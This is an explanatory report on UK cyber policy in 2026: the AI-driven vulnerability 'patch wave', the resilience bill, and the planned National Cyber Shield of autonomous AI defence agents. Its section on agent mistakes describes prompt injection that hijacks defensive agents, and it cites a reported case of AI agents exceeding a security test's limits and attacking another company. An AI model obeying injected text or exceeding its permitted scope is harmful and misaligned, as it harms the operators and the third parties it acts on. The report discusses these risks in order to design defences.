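In May 2026 the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates to fix flaws found with AI. In the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse blamed technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when companies repeatedly choose quick results over solid products. For example, a developer might save an afternoon by skipping a safety check, leaving a flaw that someone may have to fix twenty years later.

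These flaws used to come to light gradually because few people could find them. AI could squeeze years of discoveries into a much shorter period, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. AI models can now search many old programs within the same few months, so the programs' makers will have to issue many patches at about the same time. Whitehouse expected a "forced correction" affecting every type of software, including open-source programs and online services.

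In an early example, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in its Firefox browser, compared with 22 found by Anthropic's previous model, according to a security executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. One automatic update can contain hundreds of fixes, so most Firefox users didn't have to deal with each flaw separately. An organisation's workload depends less on the number of flaws than on how many products it runs, how often each one needs an update, and how many update themselves. A hospital with hundreds of specialist systems is in a much worse position than an office that uses laptops and a few online services.

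The NCSC advises organisations to list the systems that outsiders can reach from the internet, start with those, and work inwards from the edge of the network. If they can't update everything, it advises putting these systems first, followed by critical security systems. Attackers need a way into the network, so an old flaw on a public login page is usually more urgent than a worse one on a back-office computer.

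The NCSC also wants organisations to switch on automatic updates, especially "hot patches", which don't interrupt the service. Where updates can't be automatic, managers should plan for more of them and decide in advance how much disruption they will accept. Large organisations should check that their suppliers are ready too. The NCSC advises organisations with old systems that can't be patched to get them back into support or replace them. This is right but expensive, and the advice comes without funding.

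### How a backlog grows

The monitoring service resolves about 400 confirmed flaws a month across 6,000 public bodies. When government programmers spent a month in the spring searching code with AI, they produced 407 findings at nine organisations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the service looks at systems from outside and the programmers read source code. But they suggest that AI could easily find more flaws than the public sector is used to fixing.

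If discoveries and repairs are in balance, the backlog of open flaws equals the number found each week multiplied by the average number of weeks each one takes to fix. An organisation that finds 100 flaws a week and takes seven weeks to fix each one will have 700 open at any time. Now suppose AI increases discoveries fivefold.

| Flaws found per week | Average time to fix | Open flaws |
|---|---|---|
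| 100 | 7 weeks | 700 |
| 500 | 7 weeks (unchanged) | 3,500 |
| 500 | 4.2 weeks (40% shorter) | 2,100 |
| 500 | 1.12 weeks (84% shorter) | 560 |

To keep its backlog at 700 open flaws, the organisation would have to cut its fix time by 80%. Cutting the time by 84% for all flaws would shrink the backlog despite the rise in discoveries. With the 40% cut that the monitoring service achieved for flaws outside DNS, the backlog would triple. These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody has published the real rates for the public sector.

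The backlog depends on the average fix time, but the government reports the median, which can be much lower. If an organisation fixes nine flaws in eight days each and the tenth takes a year, the median is eight days but the average is almost 44. An organisation's median could therefore fall sharply while its backlog barely shrank. The monitoring service's 75% fall in critical domain-related flaws suggests this didn't happen there, but the government would give a clearer picture by also publishing the average and the number of flaws open for more than 90 days.

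The formula also assumes that the organisation can fix flaws as fast as they arrive. If its staff can fix only 100 a week and 500 arrive, the backlog grows by 400 every week and passes 20,000 within a year. More warnings would not help. The organisation would need more staff, simpler systems or automatic repair by AI agents, which may become part of the Cyber Shield. It would also have to choose which flaws to leave unfixed. This is often reasonable, because a minor flaw on an isolated test machine may never matter.

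An organisation that finds 3,500 flaws and fixes the worst 500 is safer than when it knew about none, because the flaws were there before anyone found them. A longer list of known flaws therefore doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. But the danger grows once the flaws become public or attackers can find them with the same AI models, and both are now more likely.

### Systems that nobody can patch quickly

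In November the NCSC published its annual review, which includes *Understanding the threat* (2026). The NCSC warned in its announcement of the review that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This fits Horne's assessment in his RUSI lecture that attackers will likely be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale. If the NCSC uses "likely" as British intelligence assessments normally do, it puts the probability of such attacks at about 55% to 75%.

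The forecast doesn't depend on attackers finding anything new. In his weekly *CTO at NCSC Summary* of 14 November, Whitehouse (2026) described the flaws involved in recent attacks by AI agents as "low sophistication and well understood". The attacks were fast and on a large scale, and he warned that they could overwhelm organisations without strong discipline. Until recently, a small water company with an old flaw might have been safe because no skilled attacker had time for it, but cheap AI agents would remove that protection.

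The available official figures on the government's legacy technology are old. A government review of digital services published in January 2025 estimated that legacy technology made up 28% of central government systems in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. The National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in the same month that departments were using at least 228 legacy systems and that the government didn't know how vulnerable these were to attack. Independent assessors had also found significant gaps in the security of 58 critical systems. The NAO's count dates from March 2024, two years before Mythos. It covers only systems that departments had reported, and not those of the water and power companies that NERV is supposed to search.

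Owners of these systems often have good reason not to patch them at once, because a patch may break something else and has to be tested first. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting GP surgeries. A hospital that installs every update within an hour gives attackers less time but has no chance to catch a mistake like that.

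Downtime is another obstacle. Installing a fix can mean taking a system out of use, and the operators of a chemical plant or a railway signalling system may have to wait months for a planned shutdown. A hospital can take a scanner out of use for an afternoon, but patients will miss appointments. If the hospital has only one scanner, the manager has to weigh that certain harm against a cyber attack that may never happen.

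Sometimes there is no patch to install. The supplier may have gone out of business or may no longer maintain the product, and the only engineer who understood it may have retired. Old programs also tend to depend on one another. A laboratory machine may need a control program that runs only on a version of Windows that Microsoft stopped supporting years ago, so the laboratory can't update Windows without replacing a machine that still works.

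Owners can still make such a system harder to attack by disconnecting it from the internet, putting a firewall in front of it or limiting which computers may communicate with it. A national centre could recommend the cheapest measure that would work, as well as reporting that a patch exists. These barriers need maintenance too, and the PHP attackers got into 24 firewalls, so adding barriers doesn't justify keeping a dangerous system forever.

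### The criticism of autumn 2026

When Horne launched the annual review on 3 November, he argued that Britain had bought "tech on the cheap" for decades. He predicted an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. He attributed this to old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, rather than to new forms of attack created by AI, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The NCSC called for urgent investment in resilience.

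Horne runs a government body, so this was partly a criticism of his own side. Six days earlier, the Budget had included £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils, a small sum for replacing decades of cheap technology. Ministers' most relevant response is a promise to consult in 2027 on liability for cyber breaches and on tackling insecure technology at its source. Liability could change what companies buy and sell, because at present a supplier can often save money on security while its customers bear the cost of an attack. But a consultation in 2027 is unlikely to change much by 2028.

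On 16 November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the country "underprepared" for potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks by Russia, China and Iran. The committee wrote that the government "appears complacent" and that its legislation wasn't keeping up, according to Martin (2026), *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. It called for the law to cover more organisations and for regulators to have enough resources to enforce it.

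The government normally has two months to answer a Lords committee, so its formal reply isn't due until mid-January. In the Cabinet Office announcement on 12 October, the cyber minister, Liz Lloyd, had argued that ministers were putting cyber security "at the heart of the UK's digital future" through AI pilots and a new law. "Complacent" seems a little unfair to the officials, because Knowlton-Hung had already admitted in September that departments' security scores were improving too slowly for the threat. The committee's criticism of the legislation is better founded, since the bill had been in development for more than five years.

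A survey of MPs gave similar results. In it, 51% thought Britain was failing to keep up with cyber risks, and 47% thought it was unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure, according to *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026). The survey followed attacks on European supermarkets in which hackers changed refrigerator temperature settings and spoiled the food. NCC Group, which published the survey, sells cyber security services.

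Polls of MPs often reach only about a hundred of the 650 members. If this one was a random sample of that size, its margin of error would be about nine percentage points, and the 51% might not reflect a majority of the Commons. Most MPs are also not security experts, so the survey is better evidence of political support for action than of how well defended the country is. A month earlier, the AI minister had said he wanted Britain to be "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack using artificial intelligence", an aim that could be consistent with the MPs' judgement of the present.

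On 25 November, Galbraith made the criticism most specific to the £130 million, arguing that the success of NERV and the Cyber Shield depends on execution as well as technology. Figures from the government's own programmes support his argument. Finding 407 flaws cost only £13,000 in computing, but the monitoring service still takes a median of 32 days to get an ordinary flaw fixed.

The government is paying to fix flaws as well as find them. According to Chapman, the £24 million extension of its AI trials should speed up both, starting with higher-risk systems that support essential services. January's action plan also created a Government Cyber Unit to coordinate how departments manage risks and respond to incidents, according to the UK government's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services*. Both programmes are mainly for public bodies, however, and neither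 establishes who will pay for repairs when NERV finds a flaw at a private water company.

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the 2018 regulations for essential services such as energy, water, transport and health. Operators of these services must already take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage cyber risks. When ministers introduced the bill in November 2025, they proposed extending the rules to data centres and to companies that run IT systems for others. Regulators could also apply the rules to individual suppliers if a failure would seriously disrupt an essential service.

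Under that version, an organisation would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72 hours. Regulators could fine the worst offenders up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that technology providers might also have to tell their customers about significant incidents. The bill does not cover most of central government, which promised to hold itself to similar standards through the January action plan.

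In August 2026 the government floated more measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). Peers also debated that year whether executives should be personally liable (SC Media UK, *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*). A personal penalty might get a flaw fixed faster than a fine on the company, but it could also make executives reluctant to let anyone look for flaws.

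On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the details will come later, through secondary legislation and consultation with industry. The government also proposed limiting international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

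The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter still described the bill as progressing through Parliament. The two houses must agree on the text before it can become law, and many of the duties will then need further regulations. Operators may therefore have to wait a year or more to learn exactly what they must do.

Ministers introduced the bill almost a year before they announced NERV, and none of the published changes to it would require anyone to act on a NERV warning. But if NERV told a water company about a dangerous flaw and the company did nothing, the regulator could use the warning as evidence that the company's measures fell short of its general duty to manage risks, though probably only after an inspection or an attack. The bill as introduced would also let ministers order an operator to take particular steps when national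 security is at risk, but that power would suit a few emergencies better than thousands of routine warnings.

The government could create a narrower duty requiring operators that receive a NERV warning to fix the flaw, put a barrier in front of it or explain in writing why they can't, all by a set date. American federal agencies have worked to deadlines since 2021, when CISA ordered them to fix flaws on its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. The option to explain would be important in Britain, because an operator's supplier may have vanished or the operator may lack the money for a new scanner. NERV's warnings would also need to be fairly accurate, so that operators don't have to write a formal explanation for every false alarm.

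## The National Cyber Shield: AI agents as defenders

A warning about a security flaw only helps if somebody acts on it in time, and the government is trying to use the Cyber Shield to speed up that response. The NCSC wants AI agents to find weaknesses in important British networks, watch for intruders and eventually make repairs that now have to wait for a person. So far the programme consists of a technical plan, an invitation to partners and £60 million.

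### From a speech to a budget line

When Jarvis announced the Shield in April, he wanted AI companies to help build software that finds and repairs security flaws at "machine speed", meaning in seconds or minutes instead of days or weeks. He said the work would "test the absolute limits of our engineering and innovation", Computer Weekly reported.

Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, returned to the idea on 27 May in the agency's first annual lecture, at Bletchley Park. She said GCHQ had drawn up a blueprint for the system, but the technology news site The Stack noted that she gave few details. GCHQ hoped to have it running within five years, according to The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026). Its agents would detect and flag threats to critical infrastructure, airlines, telecoms firms and other major companies. One aim was to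 make attacks like the one on Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped the carmaker's production for weeks in 2025, much less likely. Flagging a threat is a much smaller task than repairing software, so it was unclear in May how much the agents would do by themselves.

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, gave more detail on 7 July. Under his plan, the agents will first identify vulnerabilities and threats and only later automate repairs, as ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* explains. The NCSC will test the tools with people who defend networks in government and critical sectors, then try to turn what works into commercial products. The NCSC, which worked with DSIT on this, summed up the approach as "test, iterate, scale" but gave no dates, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

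On the same day, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, launched the Cyber Resilience Pledge with 60 founding signatories. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) lists the pledge's three commitments: making cyber security a board responsibility, joining the NCSC's Early Warning service and applying Cyber Essentials across the supply chain. The pledge is voluntary and has no formal link to the Shield. But Early Warning is the closest thing Britain has to the alert network the Shield would need, so companies that join it now would be obvious early partners.

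The National Cyber Action Plan, which was to cover the changing threat, resilience and economic growth, should have explained how the Shield fits with the government's other cyber work. According to the trade association techUK, the government originally meant to publish the plan at the Glasgow conference, then postponed it to the summer. It does not seem to have come out yet, although the Treasury has already funded the Shield, which is presumably part of it.

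### The six capabilities

Haigh's plan takes the terms "red" and "blue" from security exercises, in which a red team attacks a network and a blue team defends it. In the Shield, red agents would look for weaknesses and blue agents would defend against them. The NCSC lists six capabilities that this requires.

Reliable and explainable AI comes first because the owner of a system has to trust an agent before letting it change anything important. Suppose an agent cuts a network connection at three in the morning. The engineer who arrives at eight needs to know what the agent detected, what it did and how to undo it. Asking the agent helps only partly, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong. A separate record of every command would be more dependable.

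Federated agents belong to different organisations but can work together. A hospital and a power company, for example, would each run and control their own. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), the same agents can also run national operations on behalf of the UK. For that they need a secure way to identify one another. Otherwise, an attacker could set up a fake agent and send false warnings to the real ones.

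Vulnerability discovery and mitigation is the part closest to the NERV Centre's work. Mitigation is broader than patching because it includes measures such as a firewall rule that blocks an attack without removing the flaw. The NCSC wants agents to find and mitigate vulnerabilities on a scale that people couldn't manage.

Coordinated detection and response deals with attacks already under way. If an agent at a hospital detects a suspicious login from an internet address, a council's agent could search the council's records for the same address within seconds. Building the technology for this is probably easier than agreeing to share the information. Login records contain personal data, and companies don't like to tell others that someone has broken in. Pete Luban of AttackIQ, which sells tools for testing defences, told Computer Weekly that the biggest challenge would be getting government,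 infrastructure operators and private companies to share intelligence in a trusted way.

National-level scanning means automatically checking the internet addresses of critical British systems and combining the results to show how exposed the whole country is. National-level mitigation means blocking a threat for everybody at once, for example by stopping computers from connecting to a domain that criminals use. The NCSC has experience of both. Besides its scans, it has run the Protective DNS service since 2017. The service blocks lookups of known malicious domains for the public bodies that use it.

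The NCSC said that some of the capabilities on this list would need "significant progress in research". The Record reported that national scanning already existed in some form, but fully autonomous repair did not.

### One incident, step by step

The NCSC has not published a worked example, but its plan implies roughly how the agents would work together. A water company, for example, might have a server that lets engineers log in from home. The company's red agent finds that the server accepts a certain malformed login request without checking the password. It confirms this on a copy of the server, so the real one keeps running, and passes the details to the blue agent.

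The blue agent first checks the logs for signs of an intruder, because closing the hole won't remove one who is already inside. It finds none. The supplier has no patch yet, so the agent drafts a firewall rule to block the malformed request and tries it on the copy. It repeats the attack, which fails. It then tries a few dozen normal logins to check that they still work, because a rule that blocked everybody would also have stopped the attack.

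Next, the company's controls check the proposed rule against limits that managers set in advance. These limits might let an agent block a suspicious address on the public website without approval, but forbid it to touch the pumps. Changes to the login server require approval because engineers may need the server in an emergency. The system therefore alerts the engineer on call, who sees the rule, the test results and the command to reverse the rule, and approves the change.

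The NCSC hopes that owners will eventually authorise agents to make such changes on their own. Computer Weekly reports that government bodies or regulators might also set the limits. The published accounts don't settle what happens if a regulator wants an agent to act at once and the owner wants to wait.

The last step is to warn others. The supplier needs the full details to write a patch. Other water companies with the same server need only the firewall rule, but a rule that blocks a malformed request also shows an attacker what the request looks like. The PHP secret leaked even from a limited group of organisations. A network that sends new rules to thousands of agents within minutes could leak from many more places, so the NCSC may have to send some rules in a form that agents can apply but people can't easily read. If attackers are already using the flaw and controlling their victims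 through a particular domain, the NCSC could also have that domain blocked nationally.

| Step | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scan the company's addresses from outside | The NCSC already does this |
| Find a new flaw with an AI agent | Works in trials, with people checking the results |
| Draft a fix and test it on a copy | AI models can do this for some software, but the plan has no published trial on infrastructure |
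| Approve the change under the owner's rules | People do this today; approval without a person is an aim |
| Repair a live system with no human involvement | Did not exist in July, according to the NCSC |
| Warn other organisations | Alerts to people exist; secure exchange between agents is an aim |
| Block a malicious domain | Exists for public bodies; automatic national blocking is an aim |

Most of the individual steps are therefore possible now in some form. The research problem is to combine them safely enough that the on-call engineer doesn't have to step in.

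### The challenge fund and the sandbox

HM Treasury said only that the Shield's £25 million challenge fund would support "UK AI and cyber security innovators". It did not say how large an applicant could be, whether a British subsidiary of a foreign firm would qualify, or when applications would open.

The regulatory sandbox is at an even earlier stage. The Treasury wants it to help organisations deploy security agents in critical infrastructure, the public sector and industry, but has not named any rules it might relax. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, opened one of the first sandboxes in 2016. Companies in it can try a product on a limited number of real customers, and the regulator can tell them in advance how it will interpret its rules or when it won't take action against them.

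A water company would probably care most about outages. If its agent wrongly shuts down an important system, the company may have to report a serious incident and could be fined, which gives its managers reason to refuse the trial. A regulator could promise to treat such an outage leniently if the company had followed an agreed test plan. Data protection is another candidate for leniency, since an agent that watches a network will come across personal information. The Computer Misuse Act is a less likely candidate, because a regulator can't waive a criminal offence.

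The challenge fund is separate from the £100 million Sovereign AI procurement scheme, which opened its first four competitions on 31 August. According to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), the government will be an early customer for technology that is past basic research but still unproven. Companies keep the intellectual property they create, and can receive some payments upfront so that small firms without large cash reserves can compete. Three of the competitions concern NHS productivity, more efficient AI computing, and AI for the armed forces.

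In the fourth competition, companies will work with the NCSC on "agent security and resilience testing", which means finding out how AI agents can fail or come under attack and limiting the damage. The Shield's fund is for using agents in cyber defence, and the Shield can't meet its own requirement for reliable AI until somebody has a good way of testing them.

| Route | Money | Who it is for | Position |
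|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC partnership call | None published | Universities, infrastructure operators, AI labs and cyber security firms | Open since 7 July |
| Cyber Shield challenge fund | £25m | UK AI and cyber security firms | Announced 24 October, with no opening date |
| Regulatory sandbox | None published | Not stated | Scoping only |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £100m for all its competitions | British AI companies | First four competitions launched 31 August |

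In October the Treasury allocated £60 million to research and development procurement under Sovereign AI. Stan reports that this money is for the same scheme, but it is unclear whether it is in addition to the £100 million. It is separate from the £60 million for the Shield and the £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund.

### Would it stop ordinary break-ins?

Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing (authorised attacks on clients' systems) at the security company CybaVerse, welcomes the Shield's ambition but thinks it targets the wrong problem. His team commonly finds weak passwords, badly enforced multi-factor authentication, poor monitoring and careless configuration. He believes much of what lets attackers in is "a process or configuration failure" that an AI agent wouldn't flag.

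He is probably half right. An agent is well suited to finding configuration failures, since it can check every account for a missing second login step daily. AISI used models to look for insecure settings on its own platform. Process failures are harder for an agent to find. The chairman of Marks & Spencer said the intruders in the 2025 attack on the retailer got in through impersonation, which a red agent that reads code would not have prevented. A blue agent might still have detected them moving around the network afterwards.

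Luban agreed with Jepson that advanced defences won't help much while preventable weaknesses stay open, but he added that organisations can't wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before they adapt. When the plan came out, the NCSC had not yet seen a real-world attack that ran autonomously from start to finish. By November it was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, mostly on old and well-understood flaws. The rise supports Luban's point about urgency, and because most of the attacks targeted known flaws, it also supports Jepson's point about fixing preventable weaknesses.

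A cheaper programme that only got everyone to switch on multi-factor authentication might prevent more break-ins per pound than the Shield in its first few years. But the government already has such programmes, including Cyber Essentials and the pledge, and many organisations still haven't done the basics. If agents could do some of the basics for them, the Shield would most help the organisations Jepson is worried about.

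### Old systems and running costs

Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio made a more serious objection. He said most of the organisations the country relies on have old infrastructure and patch slowly, so their defences won't work at machine speed, however capable the agents are.

Suppose a company takes 32 days to fix a flaw: five to diagnose it, five to write and test the fix, and 22 to wait for a date when the system can go offline. If agents cut the first ten days to a few minutes, the fix still takes 22 days. Making the agents ten times faster would then save only minutes. The company would gain more from a second server that could take over while the first one restarts.

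The best reply is that an agent can help protect the old system during those 22 days by putting a barrier in front of it, watching it closely and disconnecting it if an attack begins. That suits a legacy machine whose supplier has disappeared, as long as the company can run without it for a while. An agent's speed doesn't help much with machinery that has to stay connected all the time.

Adjei also doubted that public bodies and infrastructure operators could afford to keep such agents running. If the government divided the £60 million among the 6,000 public bodies that its monitoring service covers, each would get a one-off £10,000. In AISI's hardest test, a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, running one agent all year would cost about $95,000, or roughly £73,000, and running 6,000 would cost over £430 million. The real bill should be far lower, because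 a defensive agent would be idle much of the time and AI prices are falling quickly. Still, the £60 million can only cover the Shield's development, and somebody else will have to pay to run it. This may be why the NCSC wants the work to lead to commercial products.

Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether the findings would "simply disappear into the abyss". The monitoring service shows that findings can lead to repairs, at least when somebody helps the owner make them. But a national network of red agents could easily produce more findings than the service's staff are used to handling.

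### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with the power to change a network can also break it, which is partly why Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do. He opened the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical while "all defensive problems are political problems". A defender who knows how to fix a vulnerability may still need permission from the department that uses the system, the supplier that maintains it and the manager responsible for any outage, and using an AI agent doesn't remove that need.

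The NCSC's plan is in tension with its own general advice. In joint guidance with other countries' agencies, summarised in New Business, it told organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports its rule that an agent isn't ready for use if people can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. Making "significant real-time changes" to a power company's network is not low-risk by any normal standard. The plan fits the advice only if the NCSC limits the Shield's agents to small jobs until there is reason to trust them with more, which its phased approach allows for but doesn't guarantee.

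Containment can fail too. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that had gone beyond the limits of a security test and attacked another company's systems. Unlike a blue agent with narrow permissions, those agents were supposed to hack. But the Shield's red agents would also be supposed to hack, and they would run close to essential services.

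Suppose 6,000 organisations across the country each let an agent make ten changes a week, and 99.9% of the changes are harmless. That leaves 60 harmful changes a week. If the errors are unrelated, each might disrupt one organisation for a morning. But if all the agents run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers together. The usual precaution is to apply a change to a few machines first and wait. This would leave everyone else exposed for perhaps an hour longer, but the added safety is usually worth the delay.

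Besides making mistakes, agents can be hijacked. They read a lot of text that outsiders can write, such as web requests, emails and error logs, and an attacker can hide instructions in it for the agent to follow. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and nobody has a complete defence against it. An attacker who tricked one agent into reporting a hospital's main supplier as malicious might get the supplier blocked across the country. The designers can reduce the risk by requiring warnings to be digitally signed, and checked before they are acted on. However, a signature proves only which agent sent a warning, so it would still be valid if someone had tricked that agent.

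Human approval would catch some of these mistakes, and it may be more practical than the phrase "machine speed" implies. Ten approvals a week at five minutes each would take less than an hour. It is harder to have a competent person available at night. In AISI's test, the model typically needed about 15 hours to take over the network, so an engineer who answered within an hour would still have had time to interrupt most of the attack. The previous model had needed about 43 hours, so that margin will shrink. People also tend to approve anything once a tool has been right a few hundred times in a row.

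A sensible division would depend on how easy each action is to reverse. Agents could block an address for an hour or isolate one office laptop by themselves, since a mistake would do little harm. They would need a person's approval before restarting a server that patients depend on, and they should probably never alter the controls of a water treatment plant. The October announcement neither promises nor rules out such an arrangement.

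### Whose models?

The NCSC calls the Shield a "sovereign" capability but, in the same plan, proposes to deliver it in partnership with leading frontier AI companies, which are American. When the Treasury announced the £60 million, Narayan said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", which still allows for heavy reliance on it.

The American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June showed that the risk of losing access is real. If similar restrictions came after hospitals and power companies had handed part of their defence to agents built on such a model, the agents could stop working overnight, and some of the staff who used to do the job might have left. A supplier could also raise its prices, withdraw a model or change how it behaves.

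Refusing foreign models would be worse, at least for now. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, organisations will need the new tools just to reach a basic level of defence, because human experts can't simply replace them. Most will use products from frontier AI companies in the short term. The commentary treats independence as a long-term question, mainly for government, defence and critical infrastructure, which are the Shield's first users.

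Open-weight models partly solve this problem, because nobody can switch off a copy that runs on British computers. But they trail the best closed models by several months, and an attacker with access to a newer model would have the advantage in the meantime. The strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, and a minister would find it hard to justify using one to defend the electricity grid. Running the model inside Britain keeps the data in the country, but someone could still have trained hidden behaviour into it, which testers can't reliably detect.

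A British frontier model would cost far more than £60 million. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion plan, but the largest American companies spend far more than that. A more realistic kind of sovereignty would be for Britain to own everything around the model: the records, the permissions, the tests and the network that links the agents. Operators who had practised the switch could then replace an American model with another within days. The challenge fund could pay for this layer, which British companies are much better placed to build than the models.

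### Five years or two

According to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*, Keast-Butler spoke in May 2026 of having the system in operation within five years, or by spring 2031. In November, NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, or by late 2028. If both timelines are taken at face value, the attacks could arrive about two and a half years before the full defence. NCSC's assessment of AI-enabled threats, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers only the period to 2028.

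The comparison is a little unfair, because "within five years" is an outer limit and the Shield could arrive in stages. The Shield also isn't the only defence. Infrastructure operators can buy security tools that use AI today, and AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces work with the NCSC on how defenders can already use AI to strengthen systems and detect threats.

Five years is also an odd length for a plan built on this technology. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double nearly 13 times before the spring of 2031. The trend may not last, but a detailed design from 2026 would almost certainly be obsolete by then. It therefore makes sense for the NCSC to test small pieces and expand the ones that work, although this leaves outsiders with no date to hold the government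 to.

Wider scanning and faster national blocking are the parts most likely to be ready by 2028, because both extend services the NCSC already runs. Autonomous repair of critical infrastructure is the least likely. The NCSC could publish dates for scanning, blocking and the first trials with network defenders, even if it can't yet predict when the rest will work.

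## The Manchester centre and the shortage of skilled staff

The NERV Centre and the Cyber Shield will need people who can tell whether an AI tool's warning is right and decide how to respond. The government is already short of such people, and it wants the AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester to train more.

Stan describes the Manchester centre as an NCSC centre that will train government cyber and AI specialists. HM Treasury wrote only that a new centre in Manchester would "develop talent", and grouped it with chip design work in Edinburgh as a way to bring jobs and training to every part of the country. These aims differ. Retraining a few hundred civil servants would do little for a school leaver in Rochdale, and taking in local people would require longer courses and many more teachers.

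As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the number of trainees, the opening date, the site or the names of any partners. It is also unclear whether "training" means a two-day course or a year's placement with the NCSC's experts. The centre may not need its own building, since civil servants often use "centre of excellence" to mean a small team that spreads good practice.

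### The other new centre in Manchester

In November, GCHQ and three universities launched a research centre in Manchester that is easy to confuse with the NCSC's centre there. It is called the Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology, or CHART, according to Telecompaper's *GCHQ, Greater Manchester universities launch human-AI research centre*. The universities are Manchester, Salford and Manchester Metropolitan, and the national partners include the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's institute for data science and AI. It is unclear how much money GCHQ is contributing.

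CHART's researchers will study how people and AI can work together, considering both national security and the future of work, according to the University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*. CHART is therefore a research centre, unlike the NCSC's, which is for training. The government does not seem to have announced a formal link between them, though GCHQ backs both.

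A link would make sense because the Shield's designers need to know how to keep engineers from approving an agent's changes without reviewing them. That depends on people as much as on software. CHART's researchers could test different approval screens or occasionally insert a bad proposal, and the NCSC's centre could then teach what worked.

### Why Manchester

GCHQ has its headquarters in Cheltenham and opened an office in central Manchester in 2019. The NCSC also hires there. GCHQ's job advertisement *NCSC AI Security Architect* lists the Manchester post as on-site. Staff can't do secret work from home, so GCHQ can mostly hire only people who live near one of its offices or will move. The Manchester office lets it recruit in a big city with around 100,000 students.

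The region also has a cyber industry. NCC Group, the security company behind the survey of MPs, has its headquarters in Manchester. The National Cyber Force, in which GCHQ and the armed forces carry out offensive cyber operations, is setting up its permanent base at Samlesbury in Lancashire, about 30 miles away. Both could supply guest teachers and experienced recruits, but they will also want to hire the people the centre trains.

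Moving civil service work out of London could also help with keeping staff, because someone who trains in Manchester is more likely to stay if they don't have to move to London for a promotion. The previous government planned to have half of UK-based senior civil servants in regional offices by 2030, according to Invest in Manchester's *Manchester to Lead as Digital and Data Powerhouse in Civil Service Overhaul*. It also planned for at least half the placements on the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate scheme, to be outside the capital.

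The government plans a large office, the Manchester Digital Campus, in the Ancoats district. Bev Craig, the leader of Manchester City Council, said in the council's *Leader response* that it would bring 7,000 jobs to the city. Some of those will presumably be existing jobs moved from elsewhere, so the figure is not a count of new civil servants, let alone cyber specialists.

Prime Minister Burnham's predecessors had already chosen Manchester for the digital campus, though his time as mayor of Greater Manchester may have helped the city's chances of getting the centre.

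The main drawback of the location is that much of Britain's AI expertise, including AISI and Google DeepMind, is in London. Manchester is a natural place to train cyber specialists, but the centre may have to bring in teachers from London for the AI half of the course.

### How short of staff the government is

In its January 2025 report on government cyber resilience, the National Audit Office found that one in three cyber security roles in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023-24. In several departments, more than half the roles were vacant. Of the specialist security architects in post, who design systems to be hard to break into, 70% were temporary.

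These figures are more than two years old, and the government has since changed how it recruits, so the position may have improved. They also combine vacant posts, where the work is not done, with posts filled by contractors, who do the work at a higher price and take what they have learned about the department's systems with them when they leave. A government review of digital services, also from January 2025, estimated that contractors cost about three times as much as civil servants.

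The one-in-three figure could also understate the shortage, because it covers only roles that departments had created. A department that needs ten specialists but has created and filled only four roles would have no vacancies.

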